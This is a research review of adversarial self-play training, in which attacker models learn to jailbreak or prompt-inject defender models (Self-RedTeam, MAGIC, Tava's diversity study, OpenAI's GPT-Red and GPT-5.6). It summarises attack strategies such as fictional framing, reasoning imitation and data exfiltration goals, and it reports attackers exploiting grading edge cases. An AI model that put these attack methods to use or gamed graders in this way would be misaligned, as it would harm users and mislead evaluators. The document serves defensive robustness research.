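La Malfa and colleagues summarise the advantage as about 15% against the original model and 10% in cross-play. These are percentage points, and the measured gaps are 15 to 17 and 11 to 12 points respectively. The gaps are uncertain because each test used 100 requests. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the 11-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 20 points.

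The comparison against the original model is good evidence that the new attackers are stronger, because the defender stays the same. The cross-play comparison changes both the attacker and the defender. La Malfa and colleagues conclude from it that Self-RedTeam's defender is more permissive, but a stronger attacker could produce the same gap. To separate these explanations, they would also need to report results for each attacker against the defender trained by the same method.

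These results are better evidence that the new method works than that sharing weights between the roles caused the problem. The new method has separate weights for each role, but it also trains adapters instead of the whole model and uses different learning rates. An experiment with one adapter shared by both roles would show whether the separation matters. Part of the gap at 3 billion parameters also has a simpler cause. Self-RedTeam's attacker often wrote advice on improving the prompt instead of an attack, according to GPT-5.4's analysis of the transcripts.

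The defenders' results are mixed as well. On WildGuardTest's jailbreaks, attack success against the smallest model was 12.2% with separate adapters and 23.4% with Self-RedTeam. At 7 billion parameters, the figures were 16.9% and 17.8%. At 14 billion, Self-RedTeam was slightly better, with 11.6% compared to 13.1% for separate adapters.

Adapter training also sometimes collapsed. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter model looked normal after 50 updates, but after 100 it had an attack success rate of 100% on two benchmarks and answered only 3.2% of harmless prompts. La Malfa and colleagues describe a typical collapsed model as producing strings of exclamation marks, so the 100% may be due more to how the benchmarks score nonsense than to harmful answers.

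### Separate models and a trained attacker

MAGIC, the method of Wen and colleagues, uses two complete models and trains each in turn while the other is frozen. Before this training starts, the attacker learns from examples of 20 rewriting strategies, because an untrained one often refuses to write attacks. In their tests on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the attack success rate on WildGuardTest was 36.5% for the original model, 25.5% for Self-RedTeam and 2.3% for MAGIC.

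That comparison favours MAGIC because it trained with the judge that scored the test, while Self-RedTeam's main models trained with a different one. When GPT-4o judged five automated attacks on HarmBench requests, MAGIC was still better on all five, but by 4 to 12 points instead of 23. The methods also differ in their training algorithms and in how they prepare the attacker, so the gap can't be attributed to separate weights.

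An attacker that keeps learning doesn't by itself explain MAGIC's advantage either. When Wen and colleagues froze the attacker after its preparation, attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the full method. The full method's defender was more helpful, answering 94.5% of harmless prompts on one test, while the one trained against the frozen attacker answered 81.2%.

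Wen and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The attacker improved early on, the defender then adapted, and the results eventually settled, which they interpret as an equilibrium. Disengagement would also make the results settle, and a best-response test on the final defender could help distinguish it from an equilibrium.

Separate weights don't guarantee a strong attacker either. AdvGRPO, the method in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also trains two models. The defender dominates if the attacker starts without preparation, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones. Over three random seeds, leaving out the preparation raised average attack success on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%, and the standard deviation from 5.4 to 16.9 points. Three seeds are too few to be sure the averages differ. Self-RedTeam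 doesn't prepare its attacker either, and that may explain some of the weakness its critics attribute to shared weights.

The same paper disputes an earlier report that joint training with GRPO is unstable. That report came from work on AdvGame, another system with two models, whose developers chose preference training instead. AdvGRPO's runs were stable in every variant, meaning that the defender stayed helpful on harmless prompts, and MAGIC also uses GRPO. Neither result explains the instability in AdvGame, but shared weights were not the cause, because its attacker and defender had separate weights.

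### Different results for the same method

Four papers report how much Self-RedTeam helped the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The table gives the attack success rates before and after training:

| Paper | WildJailbreak before | WildJailbreak after | DAN before | DAN after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% | 48.9% | 39.0% | 22.2% |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7% | 72.6% | 61.3% | 42.3% |
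| Wen and colleagues | 70.1% | 44.2% | 32.7% | 32.3% |
| *Learning to Attack and Defend* | 85.9% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 36.6% |

Liu and colleagues found that training removed almost half of the successful attacks on DAN, while Wen and colleagues found that it removed almost none. The last row's figures come from the AdvGame paper. The papers may have tested different checkpoints, and Wen and colleagues used a different judge. But the rates for the original model also vary, from 32.7% to 61.3% on DAN, so the test procedure alone can shift a result by more than most of the differences between training methods. Comparing a new defence with figures from an older paper is therefore unreliable, and the older defence has to go through the same test as the new one.

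## An attacker whose successful attacks grow alike

A trained attacker can succeed more often while its attacks become more alike. The defender then trains on a shrinking part of what a real attacker might try. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reported this narrowing in June 2026. One of its attackers, trained against a fixed GPT-4.1, almost always presented a harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. The paper suggests that narrow attacks may explain the uneven results of its defenders. After joint training with a 7-billion-parameter attacker, one defender's failure rate fell from 23.7% to 2.0% on WildGuardTest, but only from 39.3% to 25.7% on DAN's role-play jailbreaks.

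Chris Tava looked for why an attacker's successful attacks grow alike in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. Tava also recorded a defender whose training loss fell almost to zero while most attacks on it kept succeeding.

### The training loop and the three runs

The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft. Each iteration had four steps, and a fifth followed every second iteration:

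1. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours, or 1,536 in all.
2. The defender responded to each attack, and a judge model decided whether the attack had succeeded.
3. Each success earned a reward of 1 and each failure 0. The reward had no term for quality or novelty.
4. The attacker trained with GRPO on up to 512 attacks, chosen at random from the groups with mixed results (the other groups give no update).
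5. The defender trained on up to 64 successful attacks, learning to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer it had given. To limit unnecessary refusals, it also trained on up to 32 harmless requests, with its original answer as the preferred response.

Tava compared three runs of 24 iterations. The first, the co-trained run, followed all five steps. The second skipped the fifth step, which kept the defender frozen. The third differed from the first only in halving the attacker's learning rate.

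### Variety and success over 24 iterations

After every iteration, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 behaviours that were not in its training set. An embedding model turned each attack into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The distance between two attacks is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average distance between pairs of attacks for behaviour b after u iterations. Attack diversity retention (ADR) is

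$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

An ADR of 1 means the attacks for each behaviour are on average as varied as before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread. Suppose the average distance falls from 0.20 to 0.10 for one behaviour and stays at 0.30 for another. ADR is then 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. Behaviours whose attacks were more varied at the start count for more.

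| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful attacks at iteration 12 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Successful attacks at iteration 24 | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

Before training, 4.3% of attacks succeeded. The success rates in the table are all against the untrained defender, even for the two runs in which the defender was learning. They measure how much the attackers improved, but not how well the trained defenders resisted.

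In the co-trained run, variety rose before it fell. ADR was above 1 from iteration 3 to iteration 9, peaking at 1.138 at iteration 7. At iteration 8, the attacker could already break the untrained defender on 92% of behaviours within eight attempts, and its attacks were still more varied than at the start, so a developer who checked only then would have missed the later narrowing. ADR first fell below 0.75 at iteration 16.

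The slower attacker seems to have kept all its variety at iteration 12, but it had also learned much less. Tava therefore compared checkpoints where 40–50% of attacks succeeded. Average ADR at these checkpoints was 0.93 in the co-trained run, 0.68 with the frozen defender and 0.75 with the halved learning rate. These averages are rough because each comes from one to four checkpoints, but they suggest that much of the slower attacker's variety was due to its slower progress.

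In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava's earlier study, attacks narrowed by similar amounts in three co-trained runs with different random seeds, which ended with ADRs of 0.64, 0.60 and 0.62. The comparison between the three settings is weaker evidence because the new runs all used the same seed.

### Six possible causes

Tava considered six explanations, which make different predictions:

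| Possible cause | How it would narrow the attacks | What we should see if it were the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Defender adaptation | The defender learns to refuse some attacks, so fewer kinds still work | Less narrowing with a frozen defender |
| Success edge | Some kinds of attack work better from the start | Attacks that resemble earlier successes succeed more often |
| Reward reinforcement | Training makes the attacker repeat what succeeded | Successful attacks are less varied than all attacks |
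| Limit of 512 attacks per update | The selection happens to favour one kind | The selected attacks differ from the rest |
| Update size | A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow range | No narrowing with a halved learning rate |
| Measurement | Longer attacks look more alike to the embedding model | No narrowing after a correction for length |

The attacks narrowed even with a frozen defender, so narrowing doesn't require the defender to adapt. Whether adaptation delays narrowing is less certain. ADR fell below 0.75 six iterations earlier with the frozen defender than in the co-trained run, but the two runs' ADRs already differed by 0.16 at the second iteration, when their settings were still identical. At iteration 12, the four co-trained runs from both studies had an average ADR of 0.763, with a standard deviation of 0.090. The frozen run's ADR was much lower, at 0.496.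 But with only four runs for comparison, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if ADR is normally distributed.

From the first iteration onward, the successful attacks were less varied than the full set of attacks. Tava divided the average distance between successful attacks by the average distance between all attacks for the same behaviours. The ratio stayed between 0.70 and 0.93 in all three runs, and it was below 1 after all 72 attacker updates in the earlier study. An attacker that learns to write more attacks like its successes would therefore produce less varied attacks with each update.

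Attacks that resembled an earlier success were also more likely to succeed. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack for the same behaviour in the previous iteration. On average over iterations 2 to 12, the new attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if the earlier one had succeeded. This advantage was nearly the same in all three runs. It could come from a weakness in the defender, a bias in the judge or the attacks themselves. Training could also explain part of it, since an attacker that uses one pattern repeatedly may get better at it.

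The narrowing is easiest to see in the first four words of the attacks. In the co-trained run, the most common opening accounted for 7–16% of training attacks in iterations 7 to 11, and for 83–88% in iterations 21 to 24. The attacker used it for many different behaviours. By the end, the average distance between attacks for different behaviours was 0.136, smaller than the 0.211 between attacks for the same behaviour before training.

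The other openings still worked. In iterations 19 to 24, 62% of attacks with the common opening succeeded, as did 52% of the rest. GRPO nevertheless trained the attacker to avoid the rest, because it scores each attack against the average of its group. If 85% of attacks use the common opening, the average success rate is 60.5%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, about 0.49, gives the other attacks an average score of about −0.17 and the common ones about +0.03. This rough calculation agrees with Tava's records for iterations 17 to 21, when the other attacks averaged between −0.12 and −0.18.

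Even without a difference in success, GRPO can narrow what a model writes. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, studied models that solve problems with checkable answers, where the reward is also 0 or 1. Suppose two kinds of answer always succeed, and the model produces them with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. In their simplified model, the expected change after one update is

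$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right] = \eta A^{+} K\,(p_1 - p_2)$$

where K is the number of attempts in the group, $A^{+}$ is the score for a success and η is the learning rate. The more common kind gains, and the larger its lead, the faster it gains. A rare kind is missing from most groups and so gets little reinforcement. When Lochab and colleagues started a small test model with equal probabilities, it still settled on whichever kind chance had favoured early on. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly proves that training favours the correct answers that were already most probable.

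The theory makes reward reinforcement plausible, but Tava did not measure whether each update made successful attacks more probable. The indirect evidence is mixed. If success drives the choice of strategy, strategies over-represented among successes should become more common in the next iteration. The correlation between a strategy's over-representation and its change in frequency was 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30 in the three new runs, but only 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01 in the earlier ones.

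The limit of 512 attacks per update had almost no effect, since the selected attacks were as varied as the full set. Update size cannot be the main cause either, because the attacker with the halved learning rate made only small updates and its attacks still lost 30% of their variety. Very large updates may have made narrowing start earlier in the other runs, since the frozen run had the largest early updates and narrowed first.

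### Length, wording and strategy

Attacks grew longer during training, from an average of 221 characters to 311 in the co-trained run, 418 with the frozen defender and 367 with the halved learning rate. Longer attacks have smaller embedding distances even before training, which lowers ADR. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, ADR at iteration 24 was 0.68 instead of 0.552 in the co-trained run, 0.57 instead of 0.519 with the frozen defender, and 0.84 instead of 0.705 with the halved learning rate. Length explains about half of the apparent loss of variety in the run with the halved learning rate and about a tenth in the frozen one. The corrected figures are uncertain because most pairs were in the longest group by then.

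Other measures of variety gave different results. Tava also counted how many three-word sequences two attacks had in common. Attacks for the same behaviour shared very few at both the start and the end, so this measure showed no narrowing, even though most attacks by then began with the same four words.

Counting strategies can also mislead, because an attacker can spread its attempts more evenly over strategies while carrying out each one in a more uniform way. This happened in one of the earlier runs, where the average distance between attacks with the same strategy and behaviour fell from 0.208 to 0.130 as the mix of strategies became more even.

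Embedding distance is only weakly related to strategy. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts for the same harmful request using two embedding models and two lists of strategies. The average distance was 0.28–0.32 between prompts that used the same strategy and 0.35–0.45 between prompts that used different ones. On those figures, an attacker that went from using a different strategy every time to using only one would have an ADR of 0.71–0.81. Tava used another embedding model, so the comparison is loose, but an ADR near 0.55 probably reflects more than a loss of strategies. A developer could track ADR, the mix of strategies and the share of the most common opening together, since each can miss a change that the others reveal.

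### A defender with a low loss and many failures

In the co-trained run, the defender's training loss fell from about 0.62 in the first round of defender training to 0.02–0.06 in the last two. Its pair accuracy, explained below, was 1.00 from the eighth round on. Yet in iterations 21 to 24, 57–65% of the training attacks on this defender succeeded, compared with 51–67% for the frozen defender. So late in the run, the trained defender failed against its own attacker about as often as an untrained defender failed against the attacker trained on it.

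Both measurements can be right because they measure different things. The defender trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss for one pair of responses is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_h \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here x is the attack, $y_r$ the refusal and $y_h$ the harmful answer. π is the probability under the current defender, $\pi_0$ the probability under the original one, and β is 0.1. The function σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69.

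If every pair has the same loss, a loss of 0.02–0.06 means that the expression in square brackets has reached 28–39. Small changes to each token can produce this, because the probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. For a harmful answer of 600 tokens, the most that Tava allowed, lowering each token's probability by about 5–6% would be enough. That makes this exact answer extremely unlikely, but the defender could still give another harmful answer in slightly different words.

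Pair accuracy is even easier to satisfy, because the defender doesn't have to produce the preferred response. It is the share of the last 20 training pairs in each update for which the defender favours the preferred response more strongly than the original defender did. In Tava's tests, the defender always chose the most probable next token. If training raised the probability of starting with a refusal from 1% to 40%, and the other 60% went to starting a harmful answer, the defender would still give the harmful answer every time.

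Other research on DPO supports this caution. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that a model with a lower DPO loss can produce preferred responses less often. In an extreme case from *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), training a Llama model to refuse unsafe prompts lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the refusals to harmful responses. Tava's results don't show whether this happened to Phi-4-mini.

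The defender also received little training. Each update took about 12 optimiser steps (individual changes to the weights), for a total of about 144 over the run. The attacker took up to 64 steps per iteration, so up to 128 between defender updates. Late in the co-trained run, around 900 attacks succeeded in each iteration, but the defender trained on at most 64 of them every second iteration. It then faced new attacks from an attacker that had also changed.

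The loss may have fallen because the attacks became more alike. Over the first six rounds, the share of the defender's attack pairs that used a hypothetical or fictional framing rose from 16% to 56%. When attacks are more alike, what the defender learned from earlier pairs applies more directly to the next ones. The loss also compares the defender with its original version, so progress from earlier rounds carries over.

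There is weak evidence that the defender learned something useful. At iteration 24, the co-trained attacker succeeded in 83.7% of attacks on the untrained defender, compared with 57–65% of training attacks on the current defender. But these figures come from different behaviours. In the frozen run, where both kinds of test used the same defender, the corresponding figures were 67.3% and 51–67%, so the choice of behaviours could account for part of the gap. Updating the defender also did little to make attacks that resembled earlier successes less useful. Their advantage was 14.1 points just after a defender update and 12.7 points when the defender had not changed.

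A yes-or-no judge could also miss that failures are becoming less harmful. In *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76% over three rounds of attack and defence. Over the same rounds, its attacks' average score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful harmful content a response contains, fell from 0.47 to 0.22. Tava recorded only whether each attack succeeded, so the co-trained defender's failures could have become milder in the same way.

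A developer with a similar result could test the updated defender on two sets of successful attacks from before the update, those it trained on and those it did not. If it still fails on both, its behaviour has not changed despite the low loss. If it refuses only the attacks it trained on, it has memorised them. If it refuses both but fails on the next iteration's attacks, the attacker has found a new kind of attack.

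### An experiment on the reward

Tava concludes that narrowing probably starts between the judge's verdict and the attacker's next attacks. Some patterns succeed more often, and rewarding only success then makes them more common. The evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it. Tava chose only the ADR measurements up to iteration 12 in advance. The decision to continue came after those results were known, and the later readings and the analyses of successful attacks, openings and length are exploratory. They also rely on one judge and one embedding model, with no human check.

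The proposed test is to change only the reward in the loop. A developer could add a reward for attacks that differ from others in their group, or change the scores so that rare successes count for more. If ADR rose while attack success stayed the same, this would show that a different reward can preserve variety without weakening the attacker. The comparison has to be at equal success because an attacker that learns more slowly also keeps more of its variety.

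Such a result would still not prove that the original reward caused the narrowing, since a reward for variety could offset narrowing from any source. Shuffling the successes and failures within each group would help separate the causes. The attacker would train on the same number of rewards, but they would no longer depend on which attacks worked, so any remaining narrowing could not come from the success edge. Measuring the probability of a fixed set of attacks before and after each update would test the missing link directly.

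Similar changes have had mixed results elsewhere. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) added a reward for variety to an attacker's training. Some runs produced more varied attacks that worked better on goals outside the training set, but others collapsed and produced very poor attackers. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) gave a model that writes mathematical proofs more reward for correct proofs to which it had assigned a low probability. The number of different proofs fell at first and then recovered, whereas it kept falling under the other versions of GRPO.

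*DACE* (2026) applies the idea to joint training. It rewards the attacker for strategies it has used less and brings archived attacks back into the defender's training. Another approach, used for GPT-Red, is to train one attacker against many defenders.

Making the attacker's word choice more random is simpler, but it seems to help less. *Learning to Attack and Defend* tested a bonus for less predictable openings. With the bonus, the average embedding distance rose from 0.30 to 0.34, while attack success fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. The attacker wrote about documentaries, screenplays and training courses as well as novels, but it still placed nearly every harmful request inside a fictional or professional scenario.

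## GPT-Red and the defenders trained against it

An attacker that trains against a single defender can end up using only the kind of attack that works best on that model. In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker that had trained against many defenders, mainly on prompt injections. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI built the attacker and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent commercial models.

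### The attacker, the defenders and the rewards

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. A training episode goes as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as the body of an email. It gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send simulated private data to an outside address.
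2. The attacker writes drafts and tries them on the defender. It sometimes sees everything the defender did in response, and often how probable the defender found each token.
3. The attacker submits a final version. Programs and judge models check that it keeps to the rules, and an invalid attack earns nothing.
4. The defender continues its task with the final attack in place. The earlier tries don't count.
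5. Both models update on their rewards.

In agent tasks, the attacker earns its reward if the defender carries out the planted goal. The defender earns its reward only if it ignores the injection and completes the user's task, so it gains nothing by refusing to do anything. The two rewards are not exact opposites, because a defender can resist the attack and still fail the task. The defender's failure rate can therefore be higher than the attacker's success rate.

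OpenAI also trained on direct injections, in which the attacker writes a message that conflicts with the developer's higher-priority instructions. In these cases, a program usually decides whether the attacker or the defender won. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the response comes to the most harmful answer possible, so an attack can earn partial credit.

Without validity checks, GPT-Red could learn to raise its success rate by cheating. The checks allow it to change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and not, for example, the file where a user keeps standing instructions for the agent. In the jailbreak tasks, they reject an attack that already contains the harmful material and only asks for a translation.

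Some cheating got through anyway. In one example, the developer's instructions ban Unicode symbols, and the attacker asks for an answer in Chinese. The checking program counts the answer as a violation, though few people would call it a failure. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploit such edge cases. Exploiting them raises the attack success rate without revealing a weakness that anyone cares about, and a defender that trains on these attacks may learn to avoid harmless behaviour.

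### Dips and recoveries in attack success

Wallace and colleagues studied the training process in smaller experiments on direct injections. The attacker was a model without refusal training, and the defender was a smaller GPT-5 model. The attack success rate, here the share of training attacks that worked, repeatedly dipped when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Simple attempts to override earlier instructions appeared early, followed later by more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's private reasoning.

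These swings are a better sign than a flat line because they show that both sides were still learning. But the attacker's success rate can also recover because the defender has forgotten an old attack. Replaying the attacks from the previous peak would reveal whether this had happened.

Two observations suggest that the attacker was finding new attacks rather than cycling through old ones. The later strategies differed in kind from the early ones, and later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly all the saved defenders, as in the tests across generations of predators and prey. An attacker that was cycling would have done worse against some of those defenders.

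Wallace and colleagues measured the defender's progress on held-out tests of direct injection. They compared three training attackers: a fixed model that wrote attacks from a prompt, a fixed model that could also try drafts on the defender, and an attacker that learned during self-play. The defender's robustness rose fastest and ended highest with the learning attacker. The second attacker could also try drafts, so that ability can't explain the learning attacker's lead over it.

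This comparison does not include an attacker that was trained first and then kept fixed. That setup would most closely match GPT-5.6's training, because OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to write attacks for the new model. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the defender that faced such an attacker did better on one jailbreak benchmark than the defender whose attacker kept learning. It is therefore uncertain how much a commercial model would gain from training alongside its attacker.

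Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against defenders that did not learn. These attackers did well mainly against the defender they had trained against, did worse against held-out defenders, and more often relied on one kind of attack. This experiment is the most direct evidence that training against a learning defender produces a better attacker, but the paper gives no figures for it.

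### One attacker against nine defenders

In preliminary self-play runs with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using a narrow class of attacks even though the defender was also learning, as in Tava's co-trained runs. Wallace and colleagues found that adding more defenders helped keep the attacks varied, especially when the defenders were robust to different attacks. No single attack then earns a reward against all of them, so the attacker does better if it first probes the model it faces for weaknesses.

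They illustrate this with an early run against nine frozen defenders. After training, they took the attacks that had worked on each defender and tried them on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to its targets.

This test measures variety by what attacks do, which embedding distance can't capture because two attacks may share almost no words and still exploit the same weakness. But luck can produce a similar pattern, since an attack that works half the time may succeed once, be recorded as a success, and then fail on another model that is no harder to fool. The fair baseline is a second run of the same attack on its original target.

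Comparing attacks across defenders also reveals little about how varied they are against any one defender. An attacker that used nine tricks, one for each model, would look highly varied in this test, even though each defender would face the same trick every time. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks vary a lot even within one training environment, but they base this on reading the attacks and give no measure comparable to Tava's.

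### A strong attacker as a measuring instrument

A low attack success rate is better evidence of a robust defender when the attacker is known to be strong. OpenAI tested GPT-Red's strength on scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, where the injection reaches an agent through outside content. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. As an attacker, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts.

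GPT-Red's training helped most on hard problems. On ten held-out tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 kept pace with GPT-Red at first but then stalled, while GPT-Red continued to find attacks. GPT-Red also achieved all three of its goals against an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

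### Tests on harder attacks than those in training

OpenAI had several ways of keeping GPT-5.6's tests apart from its training. It measured how often each of a set of GPT-Red's attacks worked on a defender model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one data set from each domain, such as web search, and the whole domain of coding agents. Finally, it let GPT-Red attack the finished model directly. These are the main results:

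| Test | Attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half, held-out data sets and coding agents | Chosen because they had worked before | Resisted more than 50% in each group, and up to 89% | Robustness rose during training |
| Repeat of the 2025 competition | GPT-Red, trying drafts on each model | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded | Success fell with each model from GPT-5.3 on |
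| Human attacks from the competition | Fixed | Resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error | – |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | GPT-Red in held-out environments | 0.05% of attempts succeeded against Sol | Success fell from model to model |
| Imitations of the model's reasoning | Fixed, from an attacker that specialised in them | Resisted 95.9% | 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The 0.05% comes from the announcement and the other figures from the paper. None of them measures how often GPT-5.6 fails in general. The first row uses attacks selected for their success, so it should look worse than the others. Ambiguous cases and grading errors also keep some scores below 100% for any model. The competition test leaves out a commercial product's extra safeguards, so the model looks easier to attack than the product is.

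The 84% for GPT-5.1 and the 4% for GPT-5.6 also aren't comparable, because the first is a share of scenarios and the second is an average over attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives a figure of about 3.8%, apparently for the same test. Fifty attempts per scenario would break about 86% of scenarios if every attempt had an independent 3.8% chance of success, but only 3.8% if all the successes came from a few scenarios where the attack always works.

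Splitting the attacks by strength is useful, and other developers could copy it. It tests whether the defence extends to harder attacks, which a random split doesn't do because it puts equally hard attacks on both sides. But the sorting needs enough trials per attack. Suppose every attack works half the time and each gets four trials. The half with the better results would appear to succeed 69% of the time and the other half 31%, purely by luck. The paper mentions multiple trials but doesn't give the number. Luck in the sorting could make the test easier than it looks, but it would not explain why robustness rose during training, since every checkpoint faced the same attacks.

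The two halves also come from the same attacker. A defence that learned to recognise weaker forms of GPT-Red's strategies may also stop the stronger forms but remain vulnerable to a strategy GPT-Red never uses. The held-out coding tasks have a similar limit, because they were new to GPT-5.6 but GPT-Red had trained on coding environments. The human attacks come from another source, but they date from 2025 and could not adapt to the new model.

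Of these tests, the repeated competition comes closest to a best-response test. GPT-Red could revise its drafts after seeing how GPT-5.6 reacted, but its weights stayed the same. It had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had then trained on its attacks, so the defender trained last. A stricter test, which OpenAI has not reported, would freeze GPT-5.6 and continue training GPT-Red against it.

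### An outside attacker trained against GPT-5.6

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, ran such a test on two of the three GPT-5.6 models. Their attacker was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, which trained by comparing attempts within a group and could see only the target's responses. They tested it on 560 cases of indirect prompt injection against agents. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded:

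| Models the attacker trained against, in order | Tested on Luna | Tested on Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, then the model tested | 1.4 | – |
| GPT-5-nano, then the model tested | 87.5 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 93.8 | 45.0 |

The attacker in the first row had nothing to learn from because every attempt failed. The same small model, trained by the same method but with a better sequence of practice opponents, broke Luna in nearly every case. A developer who saw only the first row would wrongly conclude that both models were close to unbreakable.

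Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to train against Sol, the most robust of the three. The attacker from the last row, which hadn't been trained against Sol, broke it in 7.3% of cases within ten attempts and succeeded in 2.9% of single attempts. Training the attacker further would probably raise both figures. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because the tasks differ and Yin and colleagues ran the targets at a medium reasoning setting, while OpenAI used roughly a high one.

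A fixed set of attacks can reveal little about differences between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test of known injections in search results and function calls, on which Sol scored 0.910, Terra 0.946 and Luna 0.897. On these scores, Luna looks almost as robust as Sol, and Terra looks more robust than both. The trained attacker, however, succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 7.3% against Sol. Part of that gap exists because the attacker had trained on Luna and not on Sol, but the fixed test did not reveal how easy Luna was to break.

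### Whether stronger defenders teach the next attacker more

Wallace and colleagues expect a self-reinforcing cycle in which each more robust model gives the next attacker a better learning signal, and that attacker's attacks make the next model more robust. Greater robustness improves the learning signal only up to a point, because an attacker that almost never succeeds gets few groups with mixed results to learn from.

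If attempts are again independent and in groups of 16, about 48% of groups contain both successes and failures at a success rate of 4%, the upper limit for the repeated competition. At 0.05%, the rate for direct injections, about 99.2% of groups contain only failures. The attacker would need groups of nearly 1,400 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Wallace and colleagues don't name their training algorithm or its group size, so this example illustrates the problem but doesn't describe their system.

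By this reasoning, an attacker could still learn something about indirect injections from GPT-5.6 but almost nothing about direct ones, unless OpenAI changes how the attacker learns. OpenAI could do that in at least three ways.

Iterative search could make successful attacks more common. If an attacker can test 100 drafts before submitting, and each has an independent 0.05% chance of working, it would find a working attack in 4.9% of episodes. About 55% of groups of 16 episodes would then contain at least one success. Wallace and colleagues show that revising drafts in sequence works better than making the same number of independent tries, but they used a fixed attacker against an earlier GPT-5 model. The 0.05% may also already include the benefit of search, in which case the same search can't raise it further.

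An attacker can also get a training signal from older defenders. GPT-Red trained against a range of past models, so its rewards did not depend on breaking the strongest one. Yin and colleagues' results show that this can work, but that a weak opponent may be poor preparation for a stronger one. After training against GPT-5-nano alone, their attacker failed in all 1,800 attempts on Terra. After further training against Luna, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts on Terra. Only 6.1% of groups of ten attempts contained a success, compared with the 17.5% expected if every case had been equally hard. That was still enough to learn from, and after training against Terra, the attacker broke it in 58.3% of the same cases.

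Yin and colleagues therefore suggest that, before each stage, the developer freeze the attacker and test it on the next defender. If no attack succeeds, the attacker should train against an easier defender first. This test takes far less computation than a failed training run. It can't prove that the attacker is unable to beat the defender, because an attacker with a true success rate of 0.17% would still have about a 5% chance of failing 1,800 times in a row.

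The remaining option is partial feedback, where the reward reflects how close an attack came, so a group of failures can still contain better and worse attempts. *Learning to Inject* (2026) compares each attack with the best one found so far and counts the result towards the reward. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attacker with graded scores scored badly on every attempt at first, then found a few attacks that partly worked and quickly improved them. But graded scores are easier to exploit. Against another defence in the same paper, the attacker raised its score by repeating a string until the target echoed it.

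While GPT-Red revises its drafts, it gets partial feedback from judge models and token probabilities. Its reward for a prompt injection depends on whether the final attack worked, and only the jailbreak tasks reward partial success. The paper has no experiment that separates the effects of search, older defenders and partial feedback on an attacker's learning.

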